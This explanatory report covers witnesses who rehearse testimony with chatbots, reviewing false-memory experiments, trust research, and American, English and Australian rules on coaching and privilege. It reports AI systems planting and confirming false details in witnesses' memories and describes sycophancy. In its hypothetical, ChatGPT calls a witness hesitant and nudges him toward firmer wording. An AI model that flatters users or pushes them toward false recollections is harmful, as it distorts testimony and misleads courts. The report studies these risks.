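In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 adults a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery in a shop. The participants then played Pac-Man for about as long, and the researchers divided them at random into four groups of 50.

Three of the groups answered 25 yes-or-no questions about the video, including five with a false premise. One of the five was about a security camera at the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. One group used an online form, another used a scripted chatbot that did not comment on the answers, and the third used a chatbot that responded to the answers using GPT-4. The researchers described both chatbots to participants as an "AI police chatbot". The control group skipped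 this stage.

After another short break, all four groups answered questions such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" on a seven-point scale. The researchers counted any answer on the "yes" side as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the participants answered the same questions again.

| Group | False memories on the same day | False memories a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
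| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the five false details, not of people. The paper sometimes describes 36.4% as the share of users whom the chatbot misled, but its data show an average of 1.82 of the five false details per person. A lawyer therefore can't cite the figure to claim that a chatbot will mislead about a third of witnesses.

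Chan and colleagues emphasise that the GPT-4 group's false memories lasted. But the gap between that group and the control group shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16, because the control group's rate nearly doubled. The control participants had never seen the misleading questions, but they had answered the first memory test, which may have suggested a car or a tattoo to them. After a week, the only statistically significant difference in false memories was between the GPT-4 group and the control group.

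On a scale from 0 to 3, the GPT-4 group's confidence in its false memories averaged 1.02 on the first day, compared with 0.475 for the control group. The GPT-4 group remained more confident than the control group a week later. The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence about things that had really happened.

### How a question can plant a detail

A person has to imagine the robbers' car to answer a question about a camera near it, and may later mistake the image for a memory. Psychologists knew long before chatbots existed that the wording of a question matters. *Visual memory*, a review article, describes a classic experiment in which Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car crashes. People asked how fast the cars were going when they "contacted" each other estimated 32 miles per hour on average, while those whose question used "smashed" estimated 41.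 Loftus also worked on the robbery experiment.

Besides asking leading questions, the GPT-4 chatbot was instructed to endorse answers that accepted a false detail, with phrases such as "in line with the evidence", and often to elaborate. When one participant agreed that there was a camera near the car, the chatbot called the answer correct and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that the tattoo might have been hard to notice. That participant later reported having seen the tattoo.

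The scripted chatbot asked the same questions without this feedback, so comparing the groups gives a rough idea of how much the questions and the feedback each contributed. On the first day, the scripted chatbot's group had 16 percentage points more false memories than the control group, and the GPT-4 group had almost 10 points more than the scripted chatbot's group. Results for the online form and the scripted chatbot didn't differ significantly, which suggests that the chat format mattered less than the feedback. But the experiment can't separate the effect of confirming an answer from the effect of adding details to it.

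Some participants may have trusted the "police" without remembering a tattoo. *The misinformation effect* (2026), a replication of a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues, confirmed that misleading information distorts what people report, but attributed part of the effect to participants giving the answer they thought the researchers expected. Whether the memory itself changed matters to psychologists and to a judge deciding under Rule 612 whether a chat refreshed a real memory. It matters less to the opposing party, because either way the witness testifies to something they did not see.

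### Later experiments

No exact replication of the robbery experiment appears to have been published. The closest follow-up, by some of the same researchers, is *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), which replaced the police interview with a conversation about a news article. The 180 participants read the article and then read an AI summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. Some of the summaries and chatbots were accurate, while others mixed in false information.

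In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), each group had 36 people, and the AI was GPT-4o. People who talked to a misleading chatbot had the most false memories and the fewest correct ones. A misleading summary raised false memories only slightly, and that difference could have been due to chance. An accurate chatbot did not have the same effect as the misleading one, so the false information seems to have caused the harm, and conversation seems to have made it more effective.

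Unlike in the robbery experiment, the people who talked to the misleading chatbot were the least confident in what they remembered. A cross-examiner therefore can't assume that a witness whose memory a chatbot has distorted will sound unusually sure. The participants were also recalling an article they had just read, which is very different from recalling an accident.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, studied something closer to a witness re-reading an inaccurate summary. Their 432 participants read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident. The next day they read an AI-generated police report, which contained errors for some of them. The errors impaired their memory of the incident, but actively looking for mistakes or watching body-camera footage largely prevented this. The courier could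 similarly check a chatbot's summary against her original emails, but the warehouse employee has no recording he can use to check when the horn sounded.

A chatbot can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) showed 90 people a one-minute film of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, a third described it to a chatbot that asked prepared, neutral questions, and a third described it to a human interviewer. The rest gave no early account. When an interviewer questioned everyone a week later, the chatbot group recalled an average of 56.7 correct details, compared with 38.2 for the group that gave no early account. About 89% of what the chatbot group said was accurate, compared with 85% for the group that gave no early account. The chatbot group did about as well as the group that first spoke to a person.

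The participants described the film while it was fresh, whereas the employee began practising two weeks before his deposition, so the experiment is limited evidence about rehearsals. Dando and Adam also warn, though they did not test this, that practising some details can make people forget related ones they did not practise. A witness who spends an hour practising details about the horn might remember less about where the forklift was. Participants' confidence in their accounts did not predict how accurate the accounts were.

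All of these studies concern details, not entire events. The best-known evidence that suggestion can create a memory of a whole event is the "Lost in the Mall" study, in which some adults came to report being lost in a shopping centre as children. Chan and colleagues note that 35% of participants did so in a 2023 replication. But Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* reports a reanalysis of that replication which found that no participant had formed a fully false memory. Many had described real events or expressed serious doubt. The research gives a lawyer reason to ask whether a chatbot supplied a detail such as a tattoo or a yellow safety line, but very little reason to suggest that it made a witness remember an accident that never happened.

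### Why a rehearsal may be different

In the invented rehearsal, the chatbot asked the employee whether the horn sounded before or after the impact, a question that assumes neither answer. A mock cross-examination would include leading questions, such as "You were looking at your scanner when the horn sounded, weren't you?" But the employee has asked for hostile questions and knows the chatbot did not see the accident. Participants in the robbery experiment had reason to think the police chatbot had evidence, so its suggestions may have been harder to dismiss.

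Other differences could make a rehearsal riskier. The participants saw the video only minutes before the chatbot questioned them, and the conversation took 10 to 20 minutes. A witness may practise for hours, long after the event, and may want one version to be true. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which repeated suggestions made false memories more likely. They also point to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. An ordinary chatbot could therefore confirm a witness's mistake without being instructed to mislead.

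None of these experiments tested whether adopting firmer wording, as the employee did, makes a person feel more certain of the event. But they suggest what a cross-examiner might look for in a log. If the chatbot introduced a detail and then praised the witness for accepting it, the exchange resembles the robbery experiment. If the chatbot only asked open questions soon after the accident, the exchange resembles Dando and Adam's study, and the log may support the witness.

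### Trust in people who disclose AI use

No published mock-jury study appears to have tested how jurors react to a witness who rehearsed with a chatbot, and the 3M verdict can't substitute for such a study.

The closest experiment is *Hypothetical Courtroom* (2026), a student project at the University of Lynchburg. Participants read one of four descriptions of a trial with a psychopathic defendant and rated an expert witness. Their confidence in the expert fell significantly after they learned that the expert had used AI. The published abstract doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the drop. Because participants rated the expert both before and after learning about the AI use, they may have guessed that the researchers expected a change. The experiment also didn't test witnesses who describe an event from memory.

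Outside the courtroom, Schilke and Reimann (2025) tested in *The Transparency Dilemma* whether disclosing AI use reduces trust in people doing various kinds of work. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it. Trust fell even among people who knew AI well and used it often.

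These figures are a poor guide to how jurors would treat a fact witness. A student may think that a professor who grades with AI is avoiding work, but a juror has no reason to expect a witness to practise without help. A juror may care far more, however, if the help affected the answer, because testimony is supposed to come from the witness's own memory. The experiments also measured trust in a person or firm, not belief in a particular statement, such as the claim that the horn came first.

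The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI* reports that having one's AI use exposed later appears to damage trust even more than disclosing it voluntarily. This suggests that a witness who denies using a chatbot and then has to read from the chat log may lose more credibility than one who admits it at once. A courtroom study would have to separate the effect of lying from the effect of using AI. The researchers also say it is unclear whether the loss of trust will fade as AI becomes more common.

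The amount of detail may matter too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how readers react when a news article discloses that its writer used AI. Trust, measured by questionnaires and subscription choices, was lower only when the disclosure was detailed. Both one-line and detailed disclosures made readers more likely to check the sources. If jurors react similarly, "I practised with ChatGPT" may do little harm, while an hour of prompts read aloud could do a lot. That is a guess based on a study of news readers, however, and around two-thirds of its participants said they preferred detailed disclosures.

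### How jurors view ordinary preparation

Lawyers and consultants prepare witnesses partly to make them more confident, but greater confidence doesn't always make a witness more believable. Psychiatric News reports that mock jurors in *Expert Witness Confidence and Juror Personality* found moderately confident expert witnesses more credible than highly confident ones, and both more credible than those with low confidence. A chatbot that removes every "I think" from a witness's answers could therefore make the witness less persuasive, even if jurors never learn that a chatbot was used. The study concerned experts, though, and jurors may expect more certainty from someone who saw the event.

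*Witness preparation training with real and simulated criminal defendants* (Boccaccini, Gordon and Brodsky, 2005) reports two studies of witness training. In one, people played defendants accused of minor crimes they had not committed. They testified twice on videotape, and about half received training. This design can show whether preparation improves a witness's performance. Measuring how jurors react to learning about the preparation requires telling some jurors about it and not others.

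Katz (2011), in *The Impact of Trial Consultants on Perceptions of Procedural Justice*, ran a similar experiment on trial consultants, whose work can include preparing witnesses. She gave 255 jury-eligible people a summary of a criminal case and varied the strength of the evidence and which side had used a consultant. She found weak to moderate support for an effect of consultants on how fair the trial seemed. She did not find that the balance of consultants between the two sides significantly changed how the evidence affected the likelihood of conviction, even when the evidence was ambiguous.

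Katz also cites a 2007 study in which 18% of eligible jurors said they would be biased against a side if they knew it was the only one using a consultant. Her own results suggest that people may not vote the way they predict. Much of the objection to consultants is that only one side may be able to afford them. Jurors might be more forgiving of a chatbot that anyone can use for free, or less forgiving because no professional was responsible for its advice.

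### An experiment that would test both effects

Researchers could test this directly by staging an accident and recording it on video, so that they know exactly when the horn sounded. Several months later, they would randomly assign the witnesses to practise with an ordinary chatbot, practise with a lawyer, write notes alone or not prepare. Everyone would then answer the same questions on camera. Comparing their answers with the recording would show whether the chatbot made them more accurate, less accurate or only more certain.

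Mock jurors would then watch the filmed testimony. Some would learn nothing about the preparation, some would hear that the witness had practised with a lawyer or a chatbot, and others would also see the chat log. The researchers would have to show each testimony both with and without the disclosure, since otherwise differences in jurors' reactions might come from how well the witness spoke. If half the jurors would normally find for the courier, the usual statistical formula gives about 390 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a drop of ten percentage points. The researchers would need more people if the jurors deliberated together, because members of the same jury influence one another.

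Judges would benefit most from knowing whether the log helped jurors tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones. If it reduced trust in all witnesses equally, it would harm honest ones without helping the jury decide when the horn sounded.

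## What bar bodies and courts tell lawyers and witnesses

Lawyers have to advise witnesses about chatbots now, without waiting for an experiment like that. State rules set American lawyers' duties, and most of them follow the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules. The ABA's ethics committee publishes formal opinions interpreting the Model Rules. These opinions don't bind state disciplinary authorities, but lawyers rely on them heavily. The ABA's opinion on preparing witnesses doesn't cover chatbots, and its opinion on generative AI concerns lawyers' own use of it.

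### What American lawyers may rehearse

ABA Formal Opinion 508 (2023) treats preparing a witness as part of a lawyer's job. Georgetown Law's *The Ethics of Witness Preparation* notes that a lawyer who prepares a witness inadequately may break the Model Rules. According to the Minnesota Office of Lawyers Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the line on ethical witness preparation*, the Restatement, an influential summary of the law governing lawyers, has long accepted that preparation can include rehearsing testimony. The Restatement also lets a lawyer suggest words that make the witness's meaning clearer.

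Preparation becomes coaching when a lawyer helps a witness testify falsely or interferes with an answer. The ABA Journal's *Do this, not that, when preparing witnesses and during testimony* gives the opinion's classic examples of interference, such as winking at a witness or kicking one under the table. The Minnesota office lists less obvious violations, such as encouraging a client to misstate where she slipped and fell so that she has a valid claim, or telling a witness to "downplay" the number of preparation sessions. By the same reasoning, the company's lawyer could not advise the warehouse employee to describe an hour of mock cross-examination by ChatGPT as "looking a few things up."

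The opinion is less clear about scripts. It condemns "programming" a witness's testimony but suggests that written questions and answers may be acceptable, since lawyers also draft affidavits for witnesses to sign. The Minnesota office calls this "somewhat equivocal" and says the testimony has to be truthful. An American lawyer might therefore be allowed to write something like the 24 questions and answers in *R v FGD*, if every answer came from the witness's honest account. The sentence "The horn sounded first" would not meet that condition because it leaves out a doubt the employee had just expressed.

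Opinion 508 regulates lawyers, so an employee who practises alone breaks no ABA rule. A lawyer who sets up the session is subject to Model Rule 5.3, which makes her responsible for supervising the non-lawyers who help her, and Rule 3.4(b), which forbids her to help a witness testify falsely. If the company's lawyer tells the employee to practise on her firm's chatbot and then reads the log, she will see both his doubt and the firmer answer. She would have trouble blaming the chatbot for that answer, because she arranged the practice and could have corrected the result.

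### AI opinions for lawyers

In July 2024, the ABA issued Formal Opinion 512, which applies several of lawyers' existing duties to their use of generative AI. A lawyer must have a reasonable understanding of how the particular tool works and keep it up to date. She must also make reasonable efforts to keep client information confidential. Esquire Deposition Solutions' *Client Use of AI Creates Possibly Discoverable Information* notes that the ABA saw tools that train on what users type as a direct threat to this duty. Lawyers who manage a firm must also set AI policies and make sure staff are trained.

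A lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from it. Naman Howell's *AI After Heppner*, a Texas litigator's guide, emphasises that a standard sentence in an engagement letter is not enough. The guide contrasts this with Opinion 705, which the Texas ethics committee issued in February 2025. The opinion tells lawyers to learn in general terms how a tool works, review and perhaps renegotiate its terms, assess its data security, and train their staff. It compares AI tools with cloud storage, which an earlier Texas opinion had allowed with precautions.

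The State Bar of California published practical guidance in November 2023 telling lawyers not to enter confidential client information into tools without adequate protection. The District of Columbia Bar's Opinion 388 and the New York City Bar's Formal Opinion 2024-5, both from 2024, also address lawyers' use of generative AI in their practice. Such guidance covers what the company's lawyer should check before she pastes the employee's account into a chatbot to produce practice questions, but it doesn't govern the employee when he does the same thing at home.

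A duty to warn clients about chatbots could come from the ABA's Formal Opinion 11-459. The 2011 opinion said that a lawyer should ordinarily warn a client about the risk of exchanging emails with the lawyer through a device or account that someone else may be able to read, such as one provided by an employer. A client who pastes his lawyer's email into a consumer chatbot creates a similar risk. The argument for a duty to warn is weaker for a practice session that contains nothing from the lawyer, because the opinion protects communications between lawyer and client. For the same reason, it doesn't cover a bystander witness who isn't anyone's client.

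Much of the specific advice about clients' own chats comes from practitioners writing after *Heppner*. *Loose AI Prompts Sink Ships* (Schlissel and Caffarone, 2026), published by the New York State Bar Association, recommends that lawyers put warnings in engagement letters and email signatures, review the privacy policies of the tools their firms use, and advise clients to switch off AI notetakers during confidential calls. Such articles aren't ethics opinions, and a lawyer doesn't commit misconduct merely by ignoring one.

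### Warning witnesses and asking what they have typed

Esquire suggests warning clients as early as possible. Naman Howell's guide recommends doing it when the client hires the lawyer, because a damaging chat may already exist by the time an opponent requests documents. *Heppner* shows what a client can lose without an effective warning, although Judge Rakoff did not hold that the defence lawyers had a duty to give one.

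Most witnesses never sign an engagement letter, so they don't see the warnings in it. The courier would get the warning from her own lawyer. The warehouse employee has to hear it from the company's lawyer, who can include it at their first interview when she explains that she represents the company and not him. She has to be more careful with the bystander, because Model Rule 4.3 restricts the legal advice a lawyer may give to an unrepresented person whose interests may conflict with her client's. She can safely tell him that chatbots save conversations and that either side may ask for them. Attorney-client privilege wouldn't ordinarily cover her conversation with him, so she should assume that the courier's lawyer will later ask him what she said.

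The Texas guide also tells lawyers to ask clients which tool and platform they used, when they used it, and what they entered. Court rulings support this step more directly, as the judges in *Morgan* and in the dispute over Naomi Oreskes's prompts both ordered litigants to give definite answers about AI use. Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also requires a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing discovery responses, and she can't do that for a request about chatbots without asking her client.

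Naman Howell's guide warns that clients who have researched a case with AI may leave out facts that the chatbot treated as unimportant. A lawyer can reduce that problem by asking the courier to describe the accident before they discuss or open the chat. If they start with the chatbot's summary, the lawyer may never learn facts that it left out and the courier would otherwise have mentioned.

### Telling witnesses to keep their chats

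A lawyer who tells a witness to stop discussing the case with a chatbot should also tell the witness not to delete existing chats. Otherwise, a frightened client may take the warning "this could be used against you" as a hint to delete them. A party who expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant chats, and Model Rule 3.4(a) also forbids lawyers from unlawfully destroying or concealing potential evidence or helping someone else do so.

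In *Allied Concrete v. Lester*, a Virginia case, a lawyer gave the opposite advice about a client's Facebook page. The client was suing over the crash that killed his wife. After the defendant asked for the page's contents, the lawyer, through a paralegal, had him clean it up. The trial judge ordered the lawyer to pay $542,000 and the client $180,000. The same reasoning applies to chatbot conversations, since a damaging message is evidence whether the client wrote it to friends or to a program.

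A lawyer should not suggest that a bystander delete his AI chats, even before the bystander receives a subpoena. If the bystander later testifies that a company's lawyer told him to delete them, the deletion may hurt the company more than the chats would have.

### Rehearsing under a lawyer's direction

Some advice goes further and recommends that a lawyer direct any AI rehearsal and provide a tool with strong confidentiality terms. This advice is the least tested. Rakoff said only that a chatbot used at counsel's direction "might arguably" count as the lawyer's agent. The work-product rulings also make a lawyer's request useful, especially for a nonparty like the warehouse employee, but they don't establish that a rehearsal directed by a lawyer on an enterprise tool is privileged. *Morgan*'s contractual requirements concerned the other side's confidential documents.

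Naman Howell's guide lists two further obstacles. Courts have extended privilege under *Kovel* to people who help a lawyer, but a judge might refuse to extend it to software. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, also limits *Kovel*. The guide therefore recommends a more cautious arrangement, in which the client gives the information to the lawyer and the lawyer or her staff use the AI.

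That arrangement would work for testimony. The courier's lawyer could have a chatbot write twenty hostile questions, print them, and ask them herself in her office. *Tremblay* and *Concord* support protection for a lawyer's prompts and their outputs, and there would be no verbatim record of the courier's answers. The courier would lose the chance to practise at midnight for free. This method best protects the rehearsal, but it would also leave a judge with less evidence of how the courier's answers changed, making coaching harder to detect.

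In *Closed AI Platform Delivers Fast Answers to Lawyers During Trial*, Zheng and Fraser (2026) describe an AI platform that a company called Eudia built for their team to use in a six-week jury trial. Zheng is a lawyer at White & Case, which represented Toshiba America, where Fraser is chief legal officer. The team "never made [it] available to witnesses" and limited access to a short list of trial lawyers, staff working under their instructions, and engineers bound by confidentiality.

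Lawyers still used the platform to summarise each day's evidence, compare which topics the witnesses covered, and look for contradictions and impeachment material. Zheng and Fraser say that this left junior lawyers more time to prepare witnesses in person. They have an interest in presenting their own project favourably, and they don't report that an opponent tried to get the prompts. Their account therefore shows that a large trial team can work this way, but not that a court would protect all of that work from disclosure. A person with one lawyer and a small claim can't buy a custom platform, but can copy the team's practice of keeping witnesses off it for free.

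### England's ban on rehearsing testimony

An English lawyer who arranged a practice session about the horn would create a bigger problem than losing privilege. The leading case is *R v Momodou and Limani* (2005), which arose from a disturbance at an immigration centre run by the security company Group 4. Prosecutors charged several detainees with violent disorder and relied heavily on evidence from the company's custody officers. Some officers had attended training that Group 4's solicitors had arranged. The trial judge strongly criticised the training and told jurors it was unlawful.

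The Court of Appeal refused to overturn the convictions over the training because the jury had heard about it, but it confirmed the ban for criminal trials. It reasoned that what other people have said should influence a witness's evidence as little as practicable. Joint training is especially dangerous because witnesses may adjust their accounts to match. One-to-one training with someone who knows nothing about the case is still risky, because the witness may pick up, even unconsciously, that an answer is "not quite what is required of him".

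That last risk is the one a chatbot creates. ChatGPT had no information about what the courier or any other witness had said about the horn, but its comment that the employee's answer sounded hesitant was enough to teach him what a better answer would sound like.

*Momodou* still allows familiarisation with court procedure, and trainers can run a mock cross-examination on invented facts unlike those in the real case. *Your Witness, Or The Chatbot's?*, a note by the law firm Dechert on Mondaq, says the ban applies equally in civil cases. The professional rules for barristers also forbid them to rehearse, practise with or coach a witness about the evidence. An English barrister who followed the American advice to run a rehearsal under counsel's direction would therefore commit misconduct, however good the provider's confidentiality terms were.

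In *R v FGD*, the English case about a complainant who prepared for a rape trial with AI, the trial judge applied *Momodou* and stopped the prosecution, holding that a fair trial was impossible. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in June 2026. The complainant had given their main account in a recorded police interview, apparently years before using AI, so only their answers in cross-examination were open to suspicion. The jury could read the AI documents, hear the complainant questioned about them, and receive a firm direction from the judge. A witness who gave their only account after practising with AI would be in a weaker position.

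Neither side in the appeal argued that the documents fell outside the ban on coaching, so the court did not have to decide whether a rule developed for training by other people also covers a witness who practises alone with a program. But it said that coaching "by any means" is not permitted and that lawyers and others should firmly discourage all witnesses from using AI to prepare. In an extreme case, a judge might have to consider excluding the evidence. The court also warned that if complainants in sexual cases use AI, this may lead to a more intrusive search of their online activity.

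Under that advice, the employee shouldn't even ask a chatbot to cross-examine him about an imaginary burglary, although a human trainer could do much the same. Such broad advice is sensible for someone without a lawyer, because the practice questions can shift to the real accident as soon as the user mentions it.

### Litigation privilege in England

Litigation privilege in English law resembles American work product protection. It covers confidential communications between a client or lawyer and third parties if adversarial litigation is under way or reasonably contemplated and the sole or dominant purpose of the communication is to conduct that litigation. Legal advice privilege, the other main protection, covers confidential communications between lawyer and client, so it would rarely cover a chat that the client started alone.

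The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, adopted the dominant-purpose test in *Waugh v British Railways Board* (1979). A railway employee had died in a collision, and his widow wanted the board's internal accident report. The board had prepared it partly to improve safety and partly for its lawyers. Because the legal purpose was no more important than the safety purpose, the board had to disclose the report. If the warehouse's safety manager used ChatGPT both to investigate the forklift accident and to prepare for a claim, the chat log could have to be disclosed for the same reason.

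The courier's practice session would easily pass this part of the test, since her only purpose was to prepare for the case. She also wouldn't need to prove that a lawyer had asked for it. She would find it harder to show that the session was a confidential communication of the kind the privilege protects, or a document that deserves the same protection. The coaching ban doesn't itself cancel privilege, but an English judge might be reluctant to withhold a record of coaching from the jury.

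A non-party has a better argument for protection in England than under the wording of the American work-product rule. In *Al Sadeq v Dechert* (2024), the Court of Appeal held that a non-party can claim litigation privilege. But the clients were alleged victims of fraud with a strong interest in the prosecutions. A bystander who only wants to sound calm when testifying has no comparable interest, so extending the ruling to him would be a large step.

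### *Munir* and public AI tools

The main English comment on confidentiality came in *Munir*, a case against the Home Secretary that the Upper Tribunal decided on 17 November 2025. Khan (2026), in *The label on the tin is obviously important*, names the panel as Judges Lindsley, Keith and Blundell. The tribunal, which hears immigration cases, was dealing with lawyers who had relied on false legal authorities, and a solicitor had also admitted putting client documents into ChatGPT. According to Legal Futures' *Solicitor faces probe after putting client documents into ChatGPT*, Judge Lindsley said that this puts the information "on the internet in the public domain", which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. She contrasted ChatGPT with "closed source" tools such as Microsoft Copilot.

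The Law Gazette reports the passage as a holding, but the law firm Osborne Clarke quotes more modest wording, which begins "[w]e also observe". The tribunal was considering lawyers' conduct and did not need to decide whether an opponent could demand the documents. The remark is influential, but a court deciding a privilege dispute could depart from it.

It also has factual problems. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* (2026) points out that ChatGPT is a proprietary hosted service, not an "open-source" tool. Copilot isn't always "closed" either. Goodwin (2026) notes that many providers sell public and enterprise versions of similar tools on different terms, and the Texas guide lists the consumer version of Copilot among the tools lawyers shouldn't use for client work. Fields, a barrister, argues in *When You Upload, What Have You Disclosed?* that what happens to a document inside an AI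 tool should change how lawyers read *Munir*.

A narrower version of the tribunal's view is easier to defend. English courts accept that a client can show a privileged document to an outsider in confidence and still keep privilege against everyone else. If a provider's terms let it use and disclose what the courier types, the provider may owe her no duty of confidence, even though the public can't see the chat. That reasoning would depend on the contract, as much of the American argument about attorney-client privilege does.

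### The proposed AI declaration for English witnesses

Written statements are especially important in English civil trials because a witness's signed statement usually replaces questioning by the side that called the witness. The rules already require the statement to be in the witness's own words if practicable. In *Godwin v Godwin* (2026), the defendant and another witness had used ChatGPT for grammar, spelling and "presentation". Both said they had written the first drafts themselves, but they didn't give those drafts to the court. Mondaq's *Litigation In The Age Of AI* reports that the judge found no good reason for using ChatGPT and gave the statements less weight.

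The Civil Justice Council advises on civil procedure in England and Wales. Its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), suggested in February that lawyers who prepare trial witness statements should declare that AI had not generated the content. Generating content would include "altering, embellishing, strengthening, diluting or rephrasing" the evidence. Lawyers could still use AI for transcription. The report left out people without lawyers because its terms of reference covered only legal representatives and, later, experts.

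Gowling WLG's *AI In Court* (2026) dates the final report to 29 October 2026. The report makes 15 recommendations and changes the proposal in two ways. The witness, not the lawyer, would make the declaration, and it would say that AI had neither generated nor influenced the "substantive content" of the statement. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council Publishes Final Report On Use Of AI* (2026) says the requirement would apply whether or not the party had a lawyer, except to statements that lawyers sign for procedural purposes. Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026) describes this as the most contentious part of the consultation.

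"Influenced" has a broad meaning. Society for Computers & Law's *CJC issues final report on using AI to prepare court documents* explains that AI can influence content by affecting how someone selects, develops or evaluates it, even if the person writes every word. Suppose the employee practises with ChatGPT before signing his statement, and leaves out his doubt because ChatGPT said he sounded hesitant. He couldn't honestly make the declaration, even though he never showed ChatGPT the statement.

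If a witness signs the declaration before he rehearses, it remains true, and any objection to the rehearsal has to rest on the ban on coaching. The declaration could still help a cross-examiner, who could compare the witness's answers with a fixed account from before the rehearsal. It also relies on the witness knowing what influenced him, and the memory experiments suggest that people can adopt a false detail without realising it.

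These are recommendations, and the Civil Procedure Rules would have to change before the declaration became compulsory. The council also wants urgent work on AI use by people without lawyers, who have the most reason to turn to a chatbot. It took a different approach to experts, who could still use AI but would have to explain its influence on their reports.

### New South Wales and the rest of Australia

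New South Wales already has a ban similar to the one that the Civil Justice Council first proposed. Its Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23 prohibits using generative AI to produce the content of affidavits, witness statements and character references. It describes changes to a witness's words with the same five verbs as the council's interim proposal. The document must also state that AI was not used for these purposes. The version in NSW Government Gazette's *Supreme Court Practice Note SC Gen 23* (2025) is dated 28 January 2025 and took effect on 3 February. A party can ask permission to use AI for an attachment to a statement, but only in exceptional cases.

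*'Not a substitute'* (Neilson, 2024) reports that Chief Justice Bell said the New South Wales ban covers closed systems, including those that firms have built for themselves. American lawyers worry about the provider's terms because they can lose a legal protection through disclosure. The New South Wales rule instead protects the witness's own words, which a private chatbot can change as easily as a public one.

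In *Statement regarding use of Gen AI* (Bell, 2025), the chief justice invited lawyers to comment on the practice note by 18 December 2025. Proctor's *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), an August article in the Queensland Law Society's magazine, still cites the January 2025 version of the note and says the state's civil procedure rules now contain the same requirements. It also describes the approaches of other Australian courts.

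| Court | What it requires |
|---|---|
| New South Wales Supreme Court | No generative AI in creating or rewording a witness's written evidence, and a statement confirming this |
| Federal Court (April 2026) | Disclosure if AI has summarised or analysed material that a witness relies on |
| Supreme Court of Victoria, and Federal Circuit and Family Court (May 2026) | Written evidence that reflects the person's own knowledge and words |
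| Supreme Court of Queensland (September 2025) | Accurate references in submissions, with no specific rule on witnesses in that practice direction |

These rules concern documents. Proctor reported that, as of August 2026, no Australian court had dealt specifically with a witness who rehearsed with a chatbot. The first court to do so will probably start with the rules on coaching. Australian solicitors may not advise a witness what answers to give, but they may question and test the witness's version of events in a private meeting. A solicitor could ask the employee whether the horn came before or after the impact, but could not suggest the answer "The horn sounded first." Australian law is stricter than American law about suggested wording and more permissive than English law about practice questions.

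Another Australian rule prohibits solicitors from discussing disputed issues with several lay witnesses together. Proctor warns that AI could accidentally defeat the rule's purpose, because an assistant with access to a firm's files might use one witness's statement while drafting another's. Two independent accounts could then resemble each other without a joint meeting. A solicitor who prepares both the employee and the bystander could limit that risk by giving the program one statement at a time and keeping each witness's first draft.

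Australia also uses a dominant-purpose test for privilege. In the jurisdictions that share the uniform Evidence Acts, including New South Wales, section 120 protects confidential communications and documents that a party without a lawyer makes mainly to prepare for or conduct a case. The courier would have a good argument under that section if she represented herself and could prove her chat was confidential. If she had a lawyer, she would have to rely on section 119, which requires a connection with professional legal services. She would struggle to show that connection for a practice session she kept from her lawyer.

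Proctor advises lawyers to tell clients that their evidence must be their own recollection in their own words, and that they should not put material from the file into an AI tool or ask a chatbot what to say or what questions to expect. The employee would have needed this advice before he sent his first message to the chatbot, which was "What will the courier's lawyer ask me?" Proctor doubts that just telling clients not to use AI will work, and recommends explaining that a judge who learns they used it may reject or discount their evidence.
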